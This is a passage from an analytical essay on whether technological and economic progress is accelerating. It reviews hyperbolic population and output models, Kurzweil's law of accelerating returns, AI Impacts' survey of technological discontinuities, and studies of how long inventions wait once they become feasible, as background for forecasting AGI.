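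Wood concludes that nobody can rule out an early arrival, and he warns against confident dates in either direction. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to expect an early arrival. He doesn't estimate how likely one solution is to supply several capabilities, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare.

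### What evidence would distinguish a jigsaw from a set of coupons?

The most direct evidence is the time between one solution and the next. Suppose researchers list ten problems and solve six of them in 45 months. The table shows how long the other four will take if the time per problem is proportional to the number left, if it is constant, or if it is inversely proportional to the number left, as when collecting a full set of coupons at random.

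| Pattern | Time for first problem | Time for sixth problem | Time for the last four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 10 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Steady | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 30 months |
| Coupons | 5.3 months | 10.6 months | 111 months |

Someone who knows only that researchers have solved six out of ten problems can't choose between estimates of 10 months and 111 months. Knowing how long each solution took would help, although luck can easily hide a pattern in only six times. The forecaster also has to allow for changes in effort. If the number of researchers doubles, solutions may come faster even though the remaining problems are no easier.

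Failed attempts are informative too. If methods that failed five years ago start to work after each new advance, solving some problems is making the rest easier, as placing pieces does in a jigsaw puzzle. If research teams mostly rediscover what others already know, they are more like a collector who keeps drawing duplicate cards.

Whenever researchers solve one of the problems, they can test for dependence by checking whether the others have become easier. In Wood's example, they would retest the AI on the other six capabilities. If three had improved greatly without separate work, the forecaster should bring his date forward at once. If none had improved, he would have some evidence that the problems were separate. If the work had revealed two new problems, he should stop treating the original seven as a complete list.

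## Has progress sped up over the long run?

In November 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a formula in which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Yet it had fitted almost two thousand years of earlier population estimates with a typical error of 7 percent.

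### The population formula of 1960

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and in effect play as one team against nature. More people would then mean higher productivity, by which the three meant the birth rate minus the death rate. In symbols,

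dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the population, and a and k are constants to estimate from history. This is the growth equation for knowledge with people in place of ideas, and 1 + 1/k plays the role of φ. They estimated k at 0.99, which puts the exponent at about 2. The solution is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Roughly, you divide 179 billion by the number of years left. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

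They put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with what happened.

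| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) says the formula stopped working almost as soon as it came out, while the blog post *End of the world in 2026* dates the break to around 2000. Both are right, because the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s but the population stayed above the formula's curve until the mid-1990s. Someone who tracked only population size would have noticed the break about thirty years late.

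The formula failed because women began having fewer children. The average fell from 4.97 per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that only a deliberate control, which they called a "peoplo-stat", could hold the population steady, and they discussed taxes on large families. In most countries, parents chose to have fewer children as they got richer, although they could have fed more, so extra resources no longer led to extra people.

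The date was also less certain than it seemed. According to *End of the world in 2026*, moving it to 2100 and raising k to 1.17 still gives a reasonable fit.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used non-rival ideas to explain why a larger population would grow faster, which the 1960 formula had left unexplained. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, as Thomas Malthus did, that better technology feeds more people and leaves each of them as poor as before. Population then grows in step with technology, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the 1960 formula with an exponent of 2.

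This simple version assumes φ = 1, but Kremer shows that the loop can work with less. If land's share of income is ℓ, the growth rate of population is proportional to

N^(1 − ℓ(1 − φ)).

If land's share ℓ is one third and φ is 0, the growth rate still rises with the 2/3 power of population. If φ is −2, Jones's rough figure for the modern American economy, the exponent is zero, so the growth rate is constant. But if land's share is only a tenth, growth accelerates even with φ at −2. So progress can speed up even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as each improvement leads to more people looking for them.

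Kremer put together population estimates going back to one million BC. These growth rates follow from his figures for the last 12,000 years.

| Period | Population at start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
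| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 million | 0.54% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Growth became several hundred times faster, which no constant-rate model can match, but it didn't speed up steadily. In the first millennium AD, population grew at about a third of the rate of the previous millennium, although it started more than three times as large. Kremer can attribute later setbacks to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. He expects such shocks to average out over long periods, but the earlier slowdown lasted a thousand years.

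His more original test uses regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology by 1500, just after Europeans restored contact with the Americas.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
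|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither tool, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

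Kremer calculates that four regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. That is suggestive, but larger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would give much the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. His model is also off by a factor of six for the Americas, and probably by more, since he says his population estimate for them is on the low side. He suggests several reasons for the error, including a poor estimate of the population in 10,000 BC.

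The model allows for the slowdown after 1970. In its fuller version, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so people become richer and have fewer children.

### Does world output still point to infinity?

If progress now makes people richer instead of more numerous, population is the wrong thing to track. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used gross world product, the total output of the world economy, back to 10,000 BC. Leaving out some mathematics, his equation is

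growth rate of output = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is output, s is a constant and δ covers steady losses such as wear and tear. B corresponds to φ − 1, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. Roodman's best estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a range that works out at 0.5 to 0.75.

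In Roodman's fitted model, the chance that random shocks keep output from ever becoming infinite is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this forecast literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either speed up enormously or collapse.

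One of his simulations shows what he means by unstable. Technology, capital, population and skills all grow out of the same output. When everything except population starts at 0.03117 (in the model's own units), the economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800. When the starting value is 0.03107 instead, the economy never takes off.

One reason to distrust the 2047 date is that by 2019 the world economy was already growing much too slowly to fit it. If we ignore shocks and losses, a formula with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 percent a year.

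The model also fits the historical data oddly well. Most of the figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only about a fifth should if the model has the right amount of randomness. The recorded past is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because historians filled gaps with smooth guesses.

Roodman responds to the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find by arguing that a larger economy can spend more on research. In his illustrative model, a stationary economy is unstable unless existing technology makes further research much harder, with an exponent of −9 or lower. He reworks the figures of Bloom and colleagues to fit his equation and gets an exponent of about −3.

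I find this only half convincing as a description of the present, because in that model population has to explode along with output, and population growth has been slowing for half a century.

Roodman also argues that steady growth itself needs explaining. Economists have no simple theory of why income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while population growth there fell from 2.9 percent to 0.7 percent. Standard models produce steady growth only when economists assume it. In a plain-language post for the funder Coefficient Giving, he adds that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation.

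Progress has slowed before, as in the first millennium AD, but those slowdowns didn't break the feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who could then invent more. Alexander points out that industrial societies put their gains into machines such as tractors, which can't invent things. He thinks AI that does research could restore the loop.

### Separate modes of growth

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. His preferred model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) has three such periods.

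| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The model fits better partly because it has several growth rates and starting levels, so its curve can bend in more places.

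If growth follows a hyperbola, it picks up gradually, which gives forecasters some warning. In Hanson's account, growth can instead stay steady for centuries before a new mode, too small to notice at first, takes over. If the next mode multiplies the growth rate by about as much as earlier modes did, output would double every one to three weeks.

This is a guess based on three earlier speed-ups, one of which is the shift from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. The industrial row's doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of 11 percent a year, has also held up badly. Hanson thought the world was partway through a slow transition to that rate, with output at the time doubling about every 15 years. Starting from 2000, output took 19 years to double.

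### How much can ancient figures show?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that the ancient population figures are too poor to show steady acceleration. Kremer's own appendix includes two very different estimates for 4000 BC: 7 million people in his main source, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and 86.5 million according to the ecologist Edward Deevey. Using the atlas, population growth was about nine times as fast in the 4,000 years after that date as in the 6,000 years before, whereas using Deevey's figures, it slowed by a factor of six.

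The output series add little evidence independent of the population series. DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer, and the world income estimates he used begin in 1820. For earlier dates he estimated income from population growth, using a relation that Hanson (2000) says held from roughly 1850 to 1950. His early output figures therefore mostly reflect population. The best-known alternative, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, also relies heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Because these series share so much data, fitting a hyperbola to several of them does not provide several independent tests.

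Kremer replies that the errors are large relative to prehistoric growth rates but small in absolute terms, since growth was tiny whether it was 0.0005 or 0.002 percent a year. He also finds that growth rises with population in three other sets of estimates, including Deevey's.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman says that the post mainly tests, and rejects, the hypothesis that the growth rate is exactly proportional to size (B = 1). He thinks the test that matters is whether B is above zero, since any positive value leads to infinity.

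Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a positive B estimated over 12,000 years could come from one continuous process or from a few jumps, and we can't tell which from the figures before about 1500. Those figures do show that growth was far slower in the ancient world than in the twentieth century. Garfinkel's objection counts against a smooth law, and so against any date calculated from one.

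### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil makes a broader claim about technology itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which speeds up its progress further.

Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve. Kurzweil thinks that a new method then takes over, and that the successive S-curves together produce exponential or faster growth. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. For 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years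 from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

His mathematical model has two steps. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This is equivalent to setting φ = 1, and it gives exponential growth at a constant rate. He then adds exponentially growing spending, which is the only source of acceleration in the model and makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay rises more slowly than that, evidently because of an algebra mistake.)

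Output in this model stays finite at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges this and uses "singularity" to mean change too fast for unaided people to follow.

The computing record is impressive and covers several quite different technologies, but it doesn't show that acceleration continues forever. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, and computing per dollar has since taken longer than a year to double. Transistor counts never accelerated, even though research effort rose 18-fold.

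### Chosen milestones and borrowed trends

Kurzweil also claims that technological progress as a whole is speeding up, with its rate doubling every decade. He says the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the entire nineteenth. Nobody has a unit for overall progress, so he relies on lists of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that come closer and closer together.

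The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled one such list of milestones, objected to Kurzweil's interpretation of it. Choosing milestones is a matter of judgement, and an S-curve can fit them about as well as explosive growth can. If the S-curve is right, the pace of change is already near its peak.

Memory can also make progress seem to speed up, because recent events stand out in more detail. Suppose a writer picks events from about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap between events is about a tenth as long as the one before, so progress seems to accelerate towards the present. A writer in 1500 who chose events the same way would have seen the same acceleration towards 1500.

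Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which all showed the same acceleration. Their agreement rules out one compiler's arbitrary choices as the explanation, but the compilers could all share a bias in what they chose to list.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) thinks progress may have slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, has mainly seen the growth of computing and the arrival of the birth-control pill.

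This is another list of chosen milestones, with the same weakness as Kurzweil's. Nordmann also understates recent medical progress when he says that death rates from stroke have hardly fallen. Age-adjusted rates in rich countries had dropped substantially by 2008.

His better objection is that people apply the growth rate of computer chips to fields that have no such record. A "lab on a chip" can make many more measurements from one drop of blood, for example, but doctors already have more data than they can use. Earlier diagnosis depends on understanding disease, and that understanding doesn't improve as fast as chips do.

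The computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that even for chips, people used Moore's law loosely and with poor evidence. Kurzweil replies that transistor counts are the wrong measure, and that speed per dollar also captures better design and began growing decades before the integrated circuit. He adds that memory, communications and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially too. This is a good reply to Tuomi but only a partial one to Nordmann, because all of these technologies store, send or read information. Their improvement is weak evidence about progress in housing, transport or surgery.

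### Has fast computing sped up the whole economy?

*Is a singularity just around the corner*, a second paper by Hanson from 1998, notes that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, while consumption per person took about 35 years to double. Hanson attributes the gap to bottlenecks. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, customers would still have to pay for moving it, which he says is most of the price. Likewise, when computers get cheaper, the cost of training people to use them remains.

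Much depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Suppose computing and all other inputs start out equally important, and only computing grows. In the first case below, the two replace each other easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2), and in the second they are poor substitutes (0.5).

| Computing power | Output, easy substitutes | Computing's share of income | Output, poor substitutes | Computing's share of income |
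|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 91% | 1.98 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 99% | 2.00 | 0.01% |

If computing is a poor substitute for other inputs, a ten-thousandfold improvement in it can at most double output. But if it substitutes for them easily, computing comes to make up most of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of computing.

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize with Romer, turned this reasoning into a set of tests in 2015. If an economic singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be accelerating, and a rising share of income should be going to capital, especially to information technology. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the tests came out negative, and where a trend did go in the predicted direction, it was so slow that a singularity would still be many decades off.

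His data predate the recent advances in AI, so they can't rule out a later change. This kind of test is still more useful than a fitted curve, because it checks for signs that should appear before the explosion, and anyone can repeat it as new figures come in.

### What sped up, and what stopped

Even steady exponential growth may be too generous a description of recent productivity. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity goes up by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2 percent at first and 1 percent by the time productivity reaches 200. The yearly gains did get larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but between those dates he finds no acceleration. A follow-up, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, reports that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better. (This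 Jones is Callum Jones, a different economist from the one who gave us φ.)

| Series | When it sped up | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| World population | From prehistory to the 1960s, with long interruptions | Growth has roughly halved |
| World output | Clearly from about 1750 to the 1960s, less certainly before | No further acceleration |
| US income per person | No clear acceleration since 1820 | Steady, at about 1.7% a year on average |
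| Productivity | In steps, around 1650, 1830 and 1930 | Roughly equal yearly gains, so a falling percentage rate |
| Computing per dollar | From 1910 to about 2001 | Slower doubling since the mid-2000s |
| Transistors per chip | Never, between 1971 and 2014 | Steady doubling throughout that period |

Premise 2 of the argument for early arrival, that growing help and effort outweigh rising difficulty, therefore held for the world as a whole for a long time, because progress kept adding to the number of people who could make discoveries. It stopped holding in the 1960s, when progress stopped having this effect, and none of the economy-wide series has accelerated since.

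## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

Figures for the whole economy can hide sudden leaps in single technologies, because a leap in one field barely moves the total. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, spent several years searching the historical record for such leaps. It calls them discontinuities, meaning single advances that move a measure of performance many years ahead of its previous trend. The results are in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

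### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers chose their cases. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for steep graphs. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. For each suggestion they looked for something measurable, such as the cotton one worker could clean in a day, and kept the cases with usable data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (In her summary of the project, Katja Grace (2020) gives 37 at the start and 38 at the end.)

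They expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. If a trend looked exponential, they used its percentage growth rate instead.

A jump counted as moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it was worth more. It counted as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for a departure from it to mean much. Of the 63 events that caused a jump of at least ten years, ten produced jumps that were large and robust. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced jumps that were moderate and robust. The other 48 events belonged to trends so short, sparse or noisy that a departure from the best-fitting line wasn't very surprising.

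This method can miss a quick series of smaller steps, because the researchers treat a faster rate as the new trend once it has lasted a few data points. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, it was rising by 164 miles per hour each year, yet it never got ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about a technology even when this method finds no jump.

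### Ten jumps of more than a century

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
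| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The largest jump, and the easiest to check, came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful, which means their power doubled about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates 7,000 years. On a straight-line trend, the same increase would take about three million years.

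Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to make them. They weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power, though the evidence on cost is weak. AI Impacts' general explanation is that if crossing some threshold would bring a huge gain, people will spend up to roughly the value of that gain to cross it. Crossing it then produces a jump in performance, but not necessarily in value for money.

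The first nonstop transatlantic flight needed no new source of energy. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had been able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed liners reached in 1909, so with enough range it would have beaten the trend by only six years. Because planes lacked that range until 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the transatlantic record all at once. Range played a role similar to the last part of a device that is useless without it.

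Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the record for the crossing in 1945 was 288 knots. So as long as rockets were improving faster than planes, the record was bound to jump once a rocket had the range, though people who watched only the record would have had no warning.

The *Great Eastern* is a more doubtful case. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. If ships were growing exponentially, at the rate of the Royal Navy's largest warships, it was four centuries ahead of its time. But a hyperbola fits the growth of those warships better, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The ship never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. The hyperbola would have predicted the *Great Eastern*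 quite well, but it failed completely after that, because it reached infinite size in the late 1860s and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

### What base rate can a forecaster take from this?

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate was about 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about a 2 percent chance of one in a given trend over twenty years. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. People suggested technologies that seemed to have jumped, and the researchers then picked measures likely to show a jump, so a trend chosen at random would presumably have fewer.

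Long stretches of early history with hardly any data pull the yearly rate down, however, so it isn't simply an upper bound. Most of the jumps came after 1800. Pooling all the years of all the trends lowers the rate to about 0.02 percent a year, mostly because a few trends go back thousands of years. A rate for modern technology alone might well be higher than 0.1 percent, even after allowing for how the cases were gathered. But it doesn't seem to have been rising, as seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 came by 1960.

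Most forecasters want to know whether a technology will reach a particular level in a jump. For that, the share of all progress that came in jumps is a more useful starting point than the yearly rate of 0.1 percent. That share averaged 14 percent. It is much larger than the yearly rate because it gives little weight to long periods when nothing much improved. Like the yearly rate, it is probably too high, because it comes from the same hand-picked cases.

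Some kinds of measure jumped much more often than others. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, including less robust ones, while everything else had 0.7. A rich enough customer can order an enormous ship. Measures closer to a technology's main purpose jumped less often, and the performance of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables rose quite smoothly. The average rate of jumps is probably too high an estimate for a measure that many skilled people are already working hard to improve.

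A jump may also be a sign that the rate of progress is changing. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who have just seen a jump shouldn't assume that progress will continue at its old rate.

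### Why famous inventions often made no jump

Several inventions that people remember as revolutions produced little visible jump in the data. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Among patients who took them, penicillin seems to have been hardly more effective than an earlier drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", but it was much less unpleasant to take, so more patients probably got treated.

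Public attention can jump while performance rises smoothly, because people start to notice a product when it becomes good enough for them. Suppose a product starts at a performance level of 1 and improves by 10 percent a year. One buyer in ten will accept a level below 9, eight in ten want a level between 9 and 12, and one in ten wants more. The product takes about 23 years to reach level 9, and few people will have heard of it by then. Over the next three years it reaches level 12 and its share of buyers rises from 10 to 90 percent, although performance is still improving by 10 percent a year.

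A famous invention can also get credit that belongs to less famous ones. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed the seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far bigger jumps, although the data are too poor to be sure. American cotton production was growing very fast before Whitney's gin and stayed on the same trend after it.

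The public is sometimes excited by a real improvement that nobody quantified, such as penicillin's milder side effects, so a smooth graph doesn't prove that the excitement was mistaken. But an invention can be famous without a jump in its graph, so a forecaster can't count jumps by counting famous inventions.

### Poor first versions and fast improvement

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, observes from these cases that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland at the end of the first nonstop transatlantic flight, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message.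 But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks.

Korzekwa's explanation is that the easiest way to do something for the first time is to give up everything else. Alcock and Brown's plane needed range but didn't need to carry bombs. Teams that aim for a practical version from the start have a harder problem and tend not to finish first, as happened to Theodore Maiman's rivals with the laser. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception. Its designers had very little nuclear material and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many of the practical problems before their first test.

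Improvement then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. Korzekwa suggests that a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and that engineers learn faster once they have something to test. Moore's law is a counterexample, because progress in computer hardware stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

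Lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one. Arc lamps and then explosive flashes produced very intense light before the laser did. Steamships cut ocean crossing times to a quarter of what they had been over the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the ocean. Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. The engineers of the first telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and the cable failed as a result.

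Korzekwa didn't test these patterns statistically, and he puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. His examples come largely from the search for jumps, so they share its bias. Still, the pattern of bad first versions followed by quick improvement suggests that people will expect a useful version too late if they see a nearly useless first version and assume it will improve at the rate of the technology it replaces.

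### How long do inventions wait once they are possible?

If inventors usually make a device soon after its components exist, the arrival of the components largely determines when the device appears. But if centuries often pass first, somebody could make the device at almost any time, and forecasting its date would be close to guesswork.

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure how long inventions took to appear after they became possible in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026). He gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a list of major inventions up to 1970. For 166 of them, Claude estimated an "earliest plausible" date and an "earliest straightforward" date, which Potter compared with the date of the actual invention. He put the full prompt and all the answers online.

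| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| All 166 inventions | 64% came within 50 years of the earliest plausible date |
| All 166 inventions | 90% came within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date |
| All 166 inventions | More than half came within 10 years of the straightforward date |
| All 166 inventions | 18% waited more than a century from the plausible date, and eight inventions waited over 1,000 years |
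| The 60 made after 1900 | All came within 50 years of the straightforward date, and 75% within 10 |

Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century after they became feasible, 29 date from before 1900. The average delay was longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones. The missing piece was far more often a technology than a scientific idea. For the aeroplane, it was a light enough engine. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, dates such engines to around 1880 and judges powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, so the Wright brothers were only about fifteen years late.

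Some of the long waits are understandable. People could have made the dandy horse, a wooden bicycle without pedals, in antiquity, but it was not much use, and a good bicycle needed nineteenth-century manufacturing. Crawford (2022) points out that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. Barbed wire was probably not worth much before ranchers had to fence very large areas. Testing could also be dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu blinded his wife while working out the dose for a general anaesthetic. These reasons don't explain the wait for the stethoscope, which would have been useful earlier if anybody had thought of it. Potter thinks the same is true of the safety pin.

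The obvious weakness is that every date is a best guess by Claude, an AI model. Potter acknowledges this, though he thinks the answers are mostly pretty good. The guesses are made with hindsight about how each device eventually worked, so they may overlook obstacles that inventors at the time could not have overcome. The results also depend on which date is used, since using the "straightforward" date instead of the "plausible" one raises the share of short waits from 64 to 90 percent.

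Waits get shorter over time partly because the list can't include long waits for inventions that became possible recently. A list that ends in 1970 can include an invention that became possible in 1950 only if somebody made it within twenty years. A device that needs a transistor also couldn't have been made before transistors existed, so devices made from recent components will show short waits even if inventors haven't become any quicker. Potter's conclusion that waits are usually short is therefore safer than his conclusion that inventors now notice opportunities sooner.

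### Inventors who got there at the same time

Historians have better evidence for short waits in the many cases where people independently made the same invention. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each invented a jet engine in the 1930s. The sociologist William Ogburn, who had noticed that inventors mostly combine existing devices, published a list of such cases with Dorothy Thomas in 1922. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, they listed 150 cases, and the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961.

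Frequent coincidences like these suggest that the wait for an invention is short and that the invention did not depend on one exceptional person. Suppose that many people could make an invention, and that the average wait until someone succeeds is two years. If rivals take another two years to hear of the first success, there is a 63 percent chance that one of them succeeds independently in the meantime. If the average wait is fifty years, the chance is only 4 percent.

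However, we can't tell from lists of coincidences how many inventions had only one inventor. Coincidences also seem to have become much rarer. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of more than 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023 and found that inventions have become less and less alike. The rate of patent interferences, in which rival applicants claim the same invention, fell by 98 percent.

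Inventors who are spread more thinly should take longer to notice any particular opportunity, which seems to conflict with Potter's shorter waits. Both could be right, because his list contains only major inventions, while most patents cover minor ones. Many teams may still compete for an obvious major opportunity while thousands of small ones get no attention.

### Could AI be one insight away from a jump?

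Some people expect a jump in AI because they suspect that intelligence is simple. If one method produces most of it, researchers could make a huge jump by finding that method. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect this, including that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly and that playing the board game Go may require most of the mental moves that other thinking does. Others think researchers already have the method, in deep learning, and need only adjust it and run it on more hardware. In that case, further progress is more likely to be gradual.

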